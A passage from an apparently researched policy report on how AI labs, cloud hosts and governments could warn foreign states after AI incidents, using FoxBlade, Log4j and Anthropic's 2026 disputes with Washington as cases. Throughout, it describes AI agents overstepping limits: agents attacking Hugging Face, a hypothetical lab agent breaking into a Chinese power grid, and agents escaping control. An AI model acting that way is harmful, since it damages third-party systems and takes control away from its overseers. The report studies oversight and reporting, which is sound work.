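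Open-weight models make the rule hard to apply in full. A satellite has an owner and a launching state throughout its life, but China would not agree to take responsibility for everyone who downloads a Chinese model. The rule could work if it covered only agents that a developer runs itself, including during tests.

The American note also identifies the two Starlink satellites by their international designations, 2020-001BK and 2021-024N, so there was never any doubt about whose they were. Labs could similarly register the network addresses from which they run tests, with a telephone number that someone always answers. The power company's engineers could then have looked up the Irish address and called the lab. Registration would not help if an agent had moved to other machines, and an attacker could try to work from a registered address to pass as a harmless test, so the engineers should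 still treat the intrusion as hostile until the lab confirmed it was a test.

### Incidents that outsiders cannot detect

China could track Starlink's satellites, just as instruments at Forsmark could detect radiation from Chernobyl. China lacked only information about the operator's intentions, yet it formally complained to the United Nations. After an AI incident, a foreign government may not know the operator's intentions or even that anything has happened.

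Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry": for most kinds of AI incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see the early signs, and they have the least institutional incentive to report them. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should therefore be compulsory, and the history of the nuclear convention supports their argument. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to stay silent about Chernobyl, but could not do so because instruments in another country detected the radiation. If no instrument can do the same for AI incidents, more of the pressure to report has to come from the law.

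Some AI incidents leave signs. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before it knew who had done it, and Transluce, working from outside OpenAI, found some of the company's unreported attacks. But Services Australia noticed nothing in the Medicare portal for nearly three months. An agent that only reads files, or that logs in with a valid password, may look like an ordinary user. A loss of control could also happen entirely inside a lab's own systems, where no outsider could see it.

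Governments can reduce the asymmetry without waiting for a treaty. Under the nuclear convention, a country with no nuclear programme can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system if a neighbouring country has a nuclear programme but hasn't joined. Countries without AI labs could use similar help monitoring their own networks for automated intruders. Cloud providers' traffic records would also help, because a lab cannot easily alter them.

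Labs could also make their own records harder to dispute. A computer can reduce a file to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. A lab could send an outside body the hash of its agents' logs every hour without revealing their contents. After an incident, the lab could hand over the logs for the relevant hours, and anyone could check that they matched the hashes sent at the time. A Chinese official could then rule out that the lab had rewritten the logs after learning of the incident.

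He could not learn from the check whether the lab had left something out from the start, or whether someone in Washington had asked for the test. The check also has to be running before the accident, so a lab that began sending hashes only after an escape would prove very little.

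## Two cloud providers: Microsoft in Ukraine and Alibaba over Log4j

Cloud providers often see attacks before the victims do. Two of them have warned foreigners directly, and their governments reacted very differently. In February 2022 Microsoft told the Ukrainian government about an attack on its computers, and the White House helped the company warn other countries. Three months earlier, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud had told an American foundation about a dangerous flaw in the foundation's software, and the Chinese government punished his company for being slow to tell Beijing.

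### Hours before the invasion

On 23 February 2022, a few hours before Russian troops crossed the border, Microsoft analysts detected software erasing data on Ukrainian computers and named it FoxBlade. According to Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine*, a post from the first days of the war, the company "immediately advised the Ukrainian government" and explained how to stop it. Within three hours of the discovery, Microsoft had updated Defender, its antivirus program, to detect FoxBlade. A newspaper account reposted in HotAir's *How Microsoft entered the war in Ukraine* (2022) matches this and adds that the warning went to Ukraine's top cyberdefence authority.

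Tom Burt, the Microsoft executive responsible for countering major cyberattacks, then contacted Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser at the White House. Neuberger asked whether Microsoft would consider sharing the details with the Baltic states, Poland and other European countries. She feared that FoxBlade would spread beyond Ukraine and cripple NATO or hit Western European banks. She had made the introductions before midnight in Washington.

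Her fear was reasonable, because in 2017 an attack on Ukraine called NotPetya had spread to companies around the world. Microsoft later concluded that Russia had taken care in 2022 to confine its destructive software to particular networks inside Ukraine, although the security company Symantec found FoxBlade on the computers of Ukrainian government contractors in Latvia and Lithuania.

By this account, Microsoft warned Kyiv without waiting for permission, then called the US government, and warned third countries at that government's request. The White House told Microsoft whom to call in each capital, which it may not have known. An American official could have done the same for OpenAI in the Medicare case.

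### Why the warning worked

The Ukrainian government was already Microsoft's customer, though not yet for cloud services. Until 17 February 2022, Ukrainian law barred government bodies from keeping data in the public cloud, so a week before the invasion the state was running entirely on servers in its own buildings, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Microsoft supplied software for such servers and had spent the previous months helping Ukrainian officials respond to earlier cyberattacks. Whoever took the call on 23 February probably knew the caller, or at least how the company worked. The staff in Canberra who read OpenAI's email had no such history with OpenAI.

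The update to Defender also helped, because it protected computers that used the program without anyone having to read a message, translate it or pass it up a chain of command. An AI developer can similarly stop its agent, but it usually can't fix the vulnerability the agent used to get in.

Washington's consent was easy to get because the United States had taken Ukraine's side and had been warning of an invasion for weeks. It might have been harder to get at another time. In March 2025, during a dispute between the two governments, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images from the American company Maxar, which it had been supplying through a government programme. A foreign government that relies on an American company's warnings should assume that Washington can interrupt those too.

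Microsoft's first post condemned the invasion but did not say who had launched FoxBlade. Four months later, the company's report *Defending Ukraine* attributed the software to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Ukrainian technicians did not need the attribution to clean their machines, and by leaving it out at first Microsoft avoided a claim it might have had to correct.

However, Ukraine had no reason to suspect Microsoft of sending FoxBlade, whereas a lab whose own agent was the intruder would be a suspect. Microsoft was also helping Ukraine in a war. It suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, and by June it had committed $107 million of free technology services to move Ukrainian government data to data centres abroad. Microsoft (2026) put its total support for Ukraine at more than $700 million and extended the free cloud services to the end of 2027. This support may be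 admirable, but Moscow would hardly accept Microsoft as a neutral source about an accident, and Beijing might not either.

Microsoft's own account also deserves some caution, because the company sells cloud services. *Defending Ukraine* credits the cloud with much of the country's resilience and questions whether governments should keep their data in national data centres. The argument has some force, since Russia hit a government data centre with a missile early in the war.

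The company has since made this kind of contact more routine in Europe. Microsoft (2025) announced a European Security Program to give governments there more information about threats, building on an older programme that gives governments confidential security information about the company's products. Officials who regularly get such messages are familiar with them and less likely to mistake an urgent one for a routine tip.

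### Alibaba's email to Apache

Log4j is a free software component that other programs use to log events. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, maintain it. In 2021 it had a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting a program to log a specially written line of text, such as a chat message in the game Minecraft. By one estimate, a tenth of the world's digital systems were vulnerable.

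Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found the Log4j flaw and reported it to Apache in a private email on 24 November 2021. In December he wrote again to warn that people were starting to discuss it online. The Atlantic Council report *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) finds it hard to fault him by the normal standards of the field. He told only the people who could fix the flaw, and warned them when others began discussing it.

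The Chinese government learned of the flaw later, and not from Alibaba.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | Chen emails Apache |
| 6 December | Apache releases its first fix, according to SecurityWeek |
| 9 December | A third party tells China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), according to a Reuters report relayed by ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* |
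| 13 December | Alibaba tells the ministry |
| 22 December | Chinese media report that the ministry has suspended its partnership with Alibaba Cloud |

The Chinese government gave the date of Alibaba's own report to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that investigated the flaw for the US government. CBS News reported that the date was 19 days after Chen's first email. Robert Silvers, the board's chair, praised the engineer whose report had exposed the flaw.

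The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a platform where companies and officials share information about cyber threats. *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* (Ma, 2021), an article in the state-run China Daily, attributed the news to sources close to the ministry, which made no public statement. No fine was reported. According to the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*, membership of the platform counts as official recognition of a company's skill, so the penalty mainly affected Alibaba's standing. Alibaba owned the newspaper at the time.

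Alibaba Cloud did not contest the decision. It said that its engineer had followed "industry norms", that it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, and that it had failed to share the information in time, and it promised to improve its compliance. Alibaba had good reason not to argue, having received a 2.8-billion-dollar antitrust fine the same year.

Microsoft and Alibaba both warned the people who could limit the damage. The US government wanted Microsoft to share its warning more widely, while the Chinese government wanted Alibaba to report the Log4j vulnerability to it first, or at least not to learn of it from someone else.

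### The 2021 rules on software flaws

The industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the police ministry issued rules on hardware and software flaws in July 2021. The rules took effect on 1 September, less than three months before Chen's email, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as still in force. They treat three groups differently. The table is based on the full text in the translation that Scott and colleagues reproduce.

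| Who | Duty when they learn of a flaw | Telling people abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that supply a product | Fix the flaw and send the details to the industry ministry within 2 days | They must warn affected users and the makers of faulty components, and the rules make no exception for foreign ones |
| Companies that run a network | Check and repair it promptly | No specific rule |
| People and organisations that look for flaws or collect them | The rules encourage a report to the ministry | They may not give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's supplier |

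People who find flaws also cannot publish them before the supplier has a fix, unless the ministries agree. During "major national events" they need the police ministry's consent to publish at all. A supplier that breaks its duties and refuses to correct the breach faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, at most about 80,000 dollars, according to Duan and Xie (2021) in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. That is a small sum for a company of Alibaba's size, and losing a government partnership would matter more to it.

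Alibaba seems not to have broken the rules as written. Chen was allowed to tell Apache about the flaw, even though Apache was abroad, because it was the product's supplier. The rules encouraged Alibaba to tell the ministry but did not require it to, because the flaw was in someone else's software. Scott and colleagues say it is unclear whether the ministry relied on the rules. An anonymous source told them the ministry had more likely used a clause in Alibaba's contract for the information-sharing platform.

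The rules can also be read more strictly, because a supplier's duties extend to flaws in the components it uses, and many companies build Log4j into their own products. If Alibaba Cloud's products contained Log4j, as they very probably did, the company was arguably a supplier with two days to report the flaw, and it missed the deadline by more than two weeks. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) adopt roughly this reading in *Sleight of hand*, another Atlantic Council report, and say that companies must report flaws in products they use as well as in those they make.

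The ambiguity of the rules probably matters more than their correct interpretation. A Chinese company deciding whether to tell Beijing about a flaw now knows that a favourable reading may not protect it, so the safest course is to report to the ministry early, whatever the text says.

Foreign experts worry about the reporting because the rules require the industry ministry to pass the information to the police and to CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to cyber incidents. Cary and Del Rosso found that the partners with access to reports in the centre's database included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a company linked to military hacking. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to Congress, concludes that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted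 to the government.

Nobody has shown that this happened with Log4j. According to CyberScoop, the review board found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw before it became public, although SecurityWeek had reported that attackers probably used it before the fix. Either way, the ministry heard about the flaw too late to have given China's hackers much of a head start. The case is therefore better evidence of what Beijing wanted than of what it did with the information.

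The rules also do not seem to have stopped Chinese engineers from helping foreign software makers. Scott and colleagues examined about 24,000 published records of flaws from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5, looking for a drop in the share credited to Chinese researchers. They found that regulation had some effect, but it was smaller and less consistent than they expected. Their data were messy and covered less than a year after the rules took effect, so they could have missed a slower decline.

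The American government, like China's, wants to know about flaws for offensive purposes. Its agencies keep some of those they find for their own hackers, after an internal review of each serious case, but American companies have no general duty to hand over unfixed flaws to the government. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of rewards for finding flaws, said her greatest worry was that other countries would copy the two-day rule, since each government would then hold a store of unfixed flaws that its adversaries could steal. For the same reason, governments now writing incident rules for AI should not require the first notice to say how an agent got in.

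### What Microsoft stopped telling Chinese firms

Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws in its products before it releases the fixes, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. Members of this scheme, the Microsoft Active Protections Program, included Chinese companies. In July 2025 hackers attacked organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and the first attempts came around the time Microsoft released its fixes. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. It also investigated whether a member of the programme had leaked the details, but did not publicly accuse any.

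In August 2025 Microsoft said it would stop giving proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members would instead get a written description at the same time as the fix.

Microsoft was therefore judging companies by their home country's law as well as by their own conduct. This hurts Chinese security firms that have never leaked anything, and their customers now get protection later. But Microsoft had no good way to tell which firms were safe. Strictly, the two-day reporting duty covers only a supplier's own products, so a security firm could argue that it didn't have to report a flaw in Microsoft's. After what happened to Alibaba, few firms would want to make that argument.

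An AI lab warning a Chinese company would face the same problem. Suppose its agent had entered the power company through an unknown flaw in Chinese-made control software. If the lab told the software's maker, the maker would have two days to give the details to the ministry, and Chinese intelligence might have them soon afterwards. Power companies in other countries might use the same software without knowing about the flaw. If the lab kept quiet, the Chinese power company would remain exposed to other intruders. The lab would do best to tell the maker and the power company at once, and to give the power company the addresses, times and account names, and a way to block the entry point, but not the working attack. It could send the maker the technical details needed for a repair and press the company to warn its foreign customers the same day. The factory password in the invented case would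 be easier to deal with because the power company can change it.

The rules could also obstruct the reply. If a Chinese security firm investigated the break-in and found the flaw, it could tell the software's maker, even a foreign one, but not the American lab, which might need that information to check whether its agent had tried to exploit the same flaw elsewhere. The two governments could agree to let investigators answer a developer's questions about its own agent, although Beijing would probably want the answers to go through the CAC.

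### What the host of an AI model would know

The cloud provider in the invented case only rents out machines. In the other common ways of hosting a model, the provider may know more than the model's developer.

| Arrangement | What the cloud provider can see | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| A lab rents machines to train or test its own model | The account, the payments and the network traffic | The agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, if it logged them |
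| The provider runs the lab's model and sells access to it | Its customers' accounts and traffic, and their requests and the model's answers if it keeps or scans them | Whatever the provider passes on, which may be nothing |
| A customer runs an open-weight model on rented machines | The account, the payments and the network traffic | Nothing |

Amazon's Bedrock is an example of the second arrangement. Amazon has told its customers that it does not share their requests with the companies whose models they use. If one of those customers used Claude to attack a foreign ministry, Amazon could be better placed than Anthropic to notice. Anthropic caught the hackers it linked to China because they were using its own accounts. Microsoft (2025) says it tracks malicious use of the new AI models it releases and tries to keep known attackers off its products. Because Microsoft is looking for malicious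 customers, it may miss an agent that a legitimate customer has let loose by accident.

The last row matters for the US–China channel, which requires each country to warn about its own models. If a criminal attacked with a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing would have to report the attack without having any records of it. If the criminal had rented American machines, the cloud provider would have the account and traffic records. A rule that also required the cloud provider's government to warn would fit such cases better, and Washington could apply it to American cloud providers without waiting for Beijing to agree.

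Cloud providers often haven't looked at what their own records show, though. They do not read every customer's traffic records, and most traffic is encrypted, so the records show where a machine connected and how much data it sent but not the content. Unless an automated alarm goes off, someone usually has to complain before an employee looks. A complaint can also be a useful way to reach the lab. Engineers at the Chinese power company could look up which company the Irish IP address belonged to and write to the contact address that large providers keep for abuse reports. The provider would normally pass the complaint to its customer, the lab, which might get the power company's account of the intrusion before any government did.

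### Whom the host has to warn

Ordinary cloud contracts would not require the provider to warn the power company. They typically forbid customers to attack others, allow the provider to suspend accounts, and require it to tell customers when someone has broken into their data. In the hypothetical case, the provider would have met its contractual duties by calling the lab, which already knew. Providers usually also reserve the right to give information to the authorities, but they are not obliged to do so, and the lab's confidentiality clauses would give the provider's lawyers a reason to wait.

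European law comes closer. The NIS2 directive on network security requires cloud providers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and governments inform other affected member states. But the duty mainly concerns incidents that compromise the provider's own systems and services. An AI agent that breaks into a computer in China from a normally working data centre in Ireland has not obviously compromised either. Irish officials might not learn of the break-in, and even if they did, the directive would not require them to tell a country outside the EU.

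The AI Act's duty to report falls on a model's supplier, and a cloud company does not become the supplier by renting out machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code of Practice as developers of their own models. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report when those customers train powerful AI models. This would have given the US government some information about who was building such models on American machines, but the proposal did not cover accidents.

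A lab and its cloud provider could settle some of this in advance by contract. The lab could authorise the provider to confirm to a victim or its government that the account belonged to the lab, when the machine made the connections, and when it stopped. The provider could then share these facts in the first hours without breaching its confidentiality clause. The authorisation would cover only the lab's own tests, so it would not affect the lab's customers.

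The lab could not edit the provider's records, but they would not be fully independent of the lab. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so the host would often be vouching for a company it partly owns. A Chinese official would probably notice this and might ask for the same records from the network operators, some of them Chinese, that carried the traffic between Ireland and China.

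## Disagreements between Anthropic and the US government in 2026

China punished Alibaba Cloud for a late report by suspending an official partnership. The US government treated Anthropic more harshly in 2026. In February it ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products after Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use. In June it made the company switch off two of its newest models. In September the president denounced calls to slow AI development, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published one.

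These disputes show what the US government may do to a lab that defies it and how long the courts take to intervene, though none of them was about warning a foreign government of an accident.

### Limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

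According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category that Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs' products out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

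Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to tell every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside their military work.

In early March the department issued formal designations under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

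| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Government-wide supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocks the designation for the time being | April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |
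| Latest step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed this on 18 November |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on military systems. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

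The Washington judges interpreted their statute more broadly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority nevertheless held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a future version of Claude would refuse a military task because Anthropic builds restrictions into it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

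The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, while other agencies remain free to buy it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government only had to win once. The Washington case isn't over. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

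### What that fight would mean in an emergency

Anthropic waited 27 days for its first favourable ruling, which is fast for a court but far too slow to help in an accident. The government's first orders also went further than it was later willing to defend. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the San Francisco court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. If the president told a lab on social media not to call Beijing, its lawyers would have to decide that evening whether to obey an order that a judge might strike down a month later.

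Judges may also defer more to the government during a conflict. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against military needs during an active war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A lab that wanted to save lives abroad could cite a more serious harm than financial loss, but the government would again argue that judges should not manage a crisis.

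The dispute damaged some of the contacts needed to pass on a warning. Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security were cutting off Anthropic's products. Treasury and State are among the departments most likely to handle a message to Beijing. Their orders concerned software, and nobody forbade officials to take calls from the company. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. By April the government was discussing how to use Mythos. Senior people kept talking, but a junior official on night duty in early March might not have known whether he was allowed to help.

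Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude Gov to do, contrary to the usual assumption that the developer knows most. If an agent built on Claude Gov damaged a Chinese network, Anthropic would have no logs and no information on which to base a warning. Chinese officials might contact the company anyway, and probably wouldn't believe it if it truthfully said it didn't know what had happened.

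Michael claimed that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any control beyond its usage policy. But a lab that told officials in the first hours of a crisis that it would warn Beijing unless they objected within two hours should expect the same accusation.

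Anthropic's warnings about AI have also been used against it. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the threats from advanced models when it urged the Washington court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the company. A lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the government may cite the lab's admissions about its models in court.

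### The June order on foreign access

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals. Both were versions of the same model. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed. The company could not distinguish foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

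Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find.

The order's legal basis was export control law, which lets the government decide which goods and technology may go abroad. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which calls it the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, because showing them controlled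 technology can count as exporting it under export law.

The order did not distinguish between allies and rivals, so any foreign government or institute using the two models lost access. At least one of them, AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5 before its release, was running Mythos 5 again by 25 July, 43 days after the order. Anthropic thought officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set by statute (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

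Anthropic complied the same day, which suggests that Washington could also stop a lab from sending a warning if its order arrived before the warning went out. The ban on foreign staff might do more harm than the ban on foreign customers. Many engineers at American labs are foreign nationals, and if one of them were on call when an agent escaped, a similar order would lock out the person investigating what the model had done.

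The suspension could also have caused a false alarm. Companies had built Fable 5 into their software, which would have stopped working on a Friday evening without explanation. During a tense week, a foreign ministry whose systems failed this way might suspect an attack, and the US government would then have to warn other governments about the effects of its order.

### The September argument about slowing down

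On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

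He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators working inside each lab with the same access as employees, who would also report incidents
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify that they were keeping their promises

Anthropic committed to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the call for the AI industry to slow down, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

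Two days later, on 14 September, Trump rejected calls for his administration to slow the industry, describing them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. On 23 September, the Associated Press reported, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. China has a permanent seat on the Council, so its diplomats heard this warning from two American executives, one of whom had proposed the slowdown that Trump dismissed. On 25 September, the White House announced the incident channel with China.

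Beijing's public response suggests that it did not take the quarrel as a sign that the companies were independent of Washington. KPBS reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The editorial appeared on 13 September, a day before Trump spoke, so its writers could not have known that he would object. They did have grounds for their reading, because Amodei's essay said that global pacing would need China's cooperation but also asked Washington to keep China from buying the most advanced chips. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

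Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's point of view if the United States was also restricting China's computing power. A Chinese official could ask the same about an emergency call from Anthropic. If Anthropic told him that an AI agent had escaped and that China should disconnect part of its grid, he would have to consider whether the company wanted to protect the grid or to see how China reacted. Anthropic's disputes with the White House would not reassure him much, since he could think they were staged.

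In the worst case, a lab and the US government would send Beijing contradictory messages. The lab might say that its AI agent was in a Chinese network while the White House, unconvinced or embarrassed, denied that anything had happened. Beijing would probably believe the more alarming message and wonder why the US government had denied it.

Anthropic and the administration agree on the incident channel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded the White House in November for setting it up, while still asking it to keep the export controls. He also said that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, who might help settle disagreements between a lab and the government about whether an incident had happened.

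### What the law lets a company say abroad

No American law specifically covers a lab warning a foreign government about an AI accident. Several older laws might apply, but courts have not ruled on most of the questions such a warning would raise.

The Logan Act of 1799 comes closest to a general ban on private diplomacy. Congress passed it after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to Paris on his own to make peace with France. The act forbids a US citizen to correspond with a foreign government "without authority of the United States" in order to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American policy. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Citizens may still ask a foreign government to remedy harm that it or its people have done to them. An American lab could use this exception to complain to Beijing that someone had stolen its model, but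 not to admit that its AI agent had broken into a power company.

Read literally, the Act comes close to covering the hypothetical case. The lab would be calling Beijing to influence what the Chinese government did next, and if Chinese officials already suspected an attack, there would arguably be a dispute. Calling the power company instead might not avoid the problem, because the Chinese state owns most of the power industry and power company managers might count as government agents. But a lab that only describes what its software did is hardly negotiating, and a prosecutor would have to prove the lab's intent. Prosecutors have charged only two people under the Act, a Kentucky farmer in 1803 over a newspaper article and a merchant in 1852 over a letter to the Mexican president, and neither was convicted.

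Export controls are the more serious threat because the government enforces them. They cover technology as well as goods, and might cover a description of how an agent broke into a system. They almost certainly would not cover the times and addresses in a first notice. The Commerce Department's rules on hacking tools also exclude technical information that people exchange to fix a flaw or respond to a cyber incident, provided it goes to those responsible for the repair. This exclusion, adopted in 2021, would apply to much of the information the Chinese power company needed. Separate rules restrict what may go to Chinese military intelligence, so the lab should be careful about who is on the call. The department can also impose a new restriction on one company in a single evening, as Anthropic learned in June.

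Secrecy law would matter if the lab did classified work. Anthropic has had a Top Secret clearance, and employees with clearances promise not to reveal what they learn through them. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or has commissioned, so the logs of a lab's own test should remain unclassified. But if an official told a cleared employee that American spies were inside the same Chinese network, she could not repeat it, even to explain to colleagues why the lab should stay silent.

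The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' and to provide information. It does not forbid companies from talking to foreigners, but the US government could use it to claim Anthropic's engineers for its own investigation, which might leave nobody to answer China's questions.

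| Law | What courts have decided | What lawyers can still argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Act | No court has convicted anyone. A federal judge in 1964 doubted, in passing, that its wording was clear enough to be constitutional. | Whether "citizen" includes a company, and whether a safety warning is an attempt to influence a dispute |
| Export controls | Courts enforce them against individuals. A Tennessee professor went to prison for sharing military research data with foreign students. | Whether the government can use them to stop a plain factual warning |
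| Secrecy duties | The Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's secrecy agreement in 1980. | Whether the government could classify a lab's own records after an accident |
| Defense Production Act | No court has ruled on using it to control an AI lab. | Whether it can force a company to remove a model's restrictions |
| First Amendment | Judge Lin ruled that the government may not punish a company for publicly criticising it. | Whether the same protection covers a private message to a foreign government |

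The First Amendment's protection may be weaker for private messages sent abroad. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign groups that the government lists as terrorist organizations, even advice on resolving disputes peacefully. China's government is not such a group, but the case shows that judges will accept limits on helpful speech to foreigners when officials cite national security.

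A lab could avoid many of these problems by publishing its warning. Published information generally falls outside the Commerce Department's controls, and in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing secret documents. But a public warning would help other attackers, and it would push Beijing to respond in public, where it is hardest to back down. A company might also face conflicting legal duties, since the European Union could require a report that Washington had forbidden.

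### The case for a right to warn

Under American common law, a person who creates a danger, even innocently, generally has a duty to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. By that standard, a lab whose agent is loose in a hospital's network should tell the hospital at once, whatever country the hospital is in. The lab may be the only party that knows. If it has to wait for government permission, patients could die because an official was asleep or two departments could not agree.

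For about a century, the international convention on safety at sea has required a captain who meets dangerous ice or a drifting wreck to warn nearby ships and the authorities by every means available. The captain does this without asking his own government first, and the duty applies whichever flag the other ships fly.

The US government also accepts a duty to warn. Under a 2015 directive, American intelligence agencies that learn of an impending threat to kill or seriously injure someone must warn the intended victim, whether or not that person is American. US officials said they had warned Iran before the Islamic State bombing in Kerman in January 2024, and Russia before the attack on a Moscow concert hall that March. Since the United States warns even its adversaries about attacks planned by others, it is hard to explain why an American company should keep quiet about its own accident.

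A right to warn would also protect Americans, because Beijing might retaliate for an accident while an embarrassed US government was still silent. The right could be limited to an initial notice of the basic facts.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a related right in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to be able to raise safety concerns with their boards, regulators and, if necessary, the public, without retaliation. They did not mention foreign governments, and their letter concerned employees who disagreed with their companies, not companies that disagree with their governments, which have more legal resources and more at stake.

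### The case for a government veto

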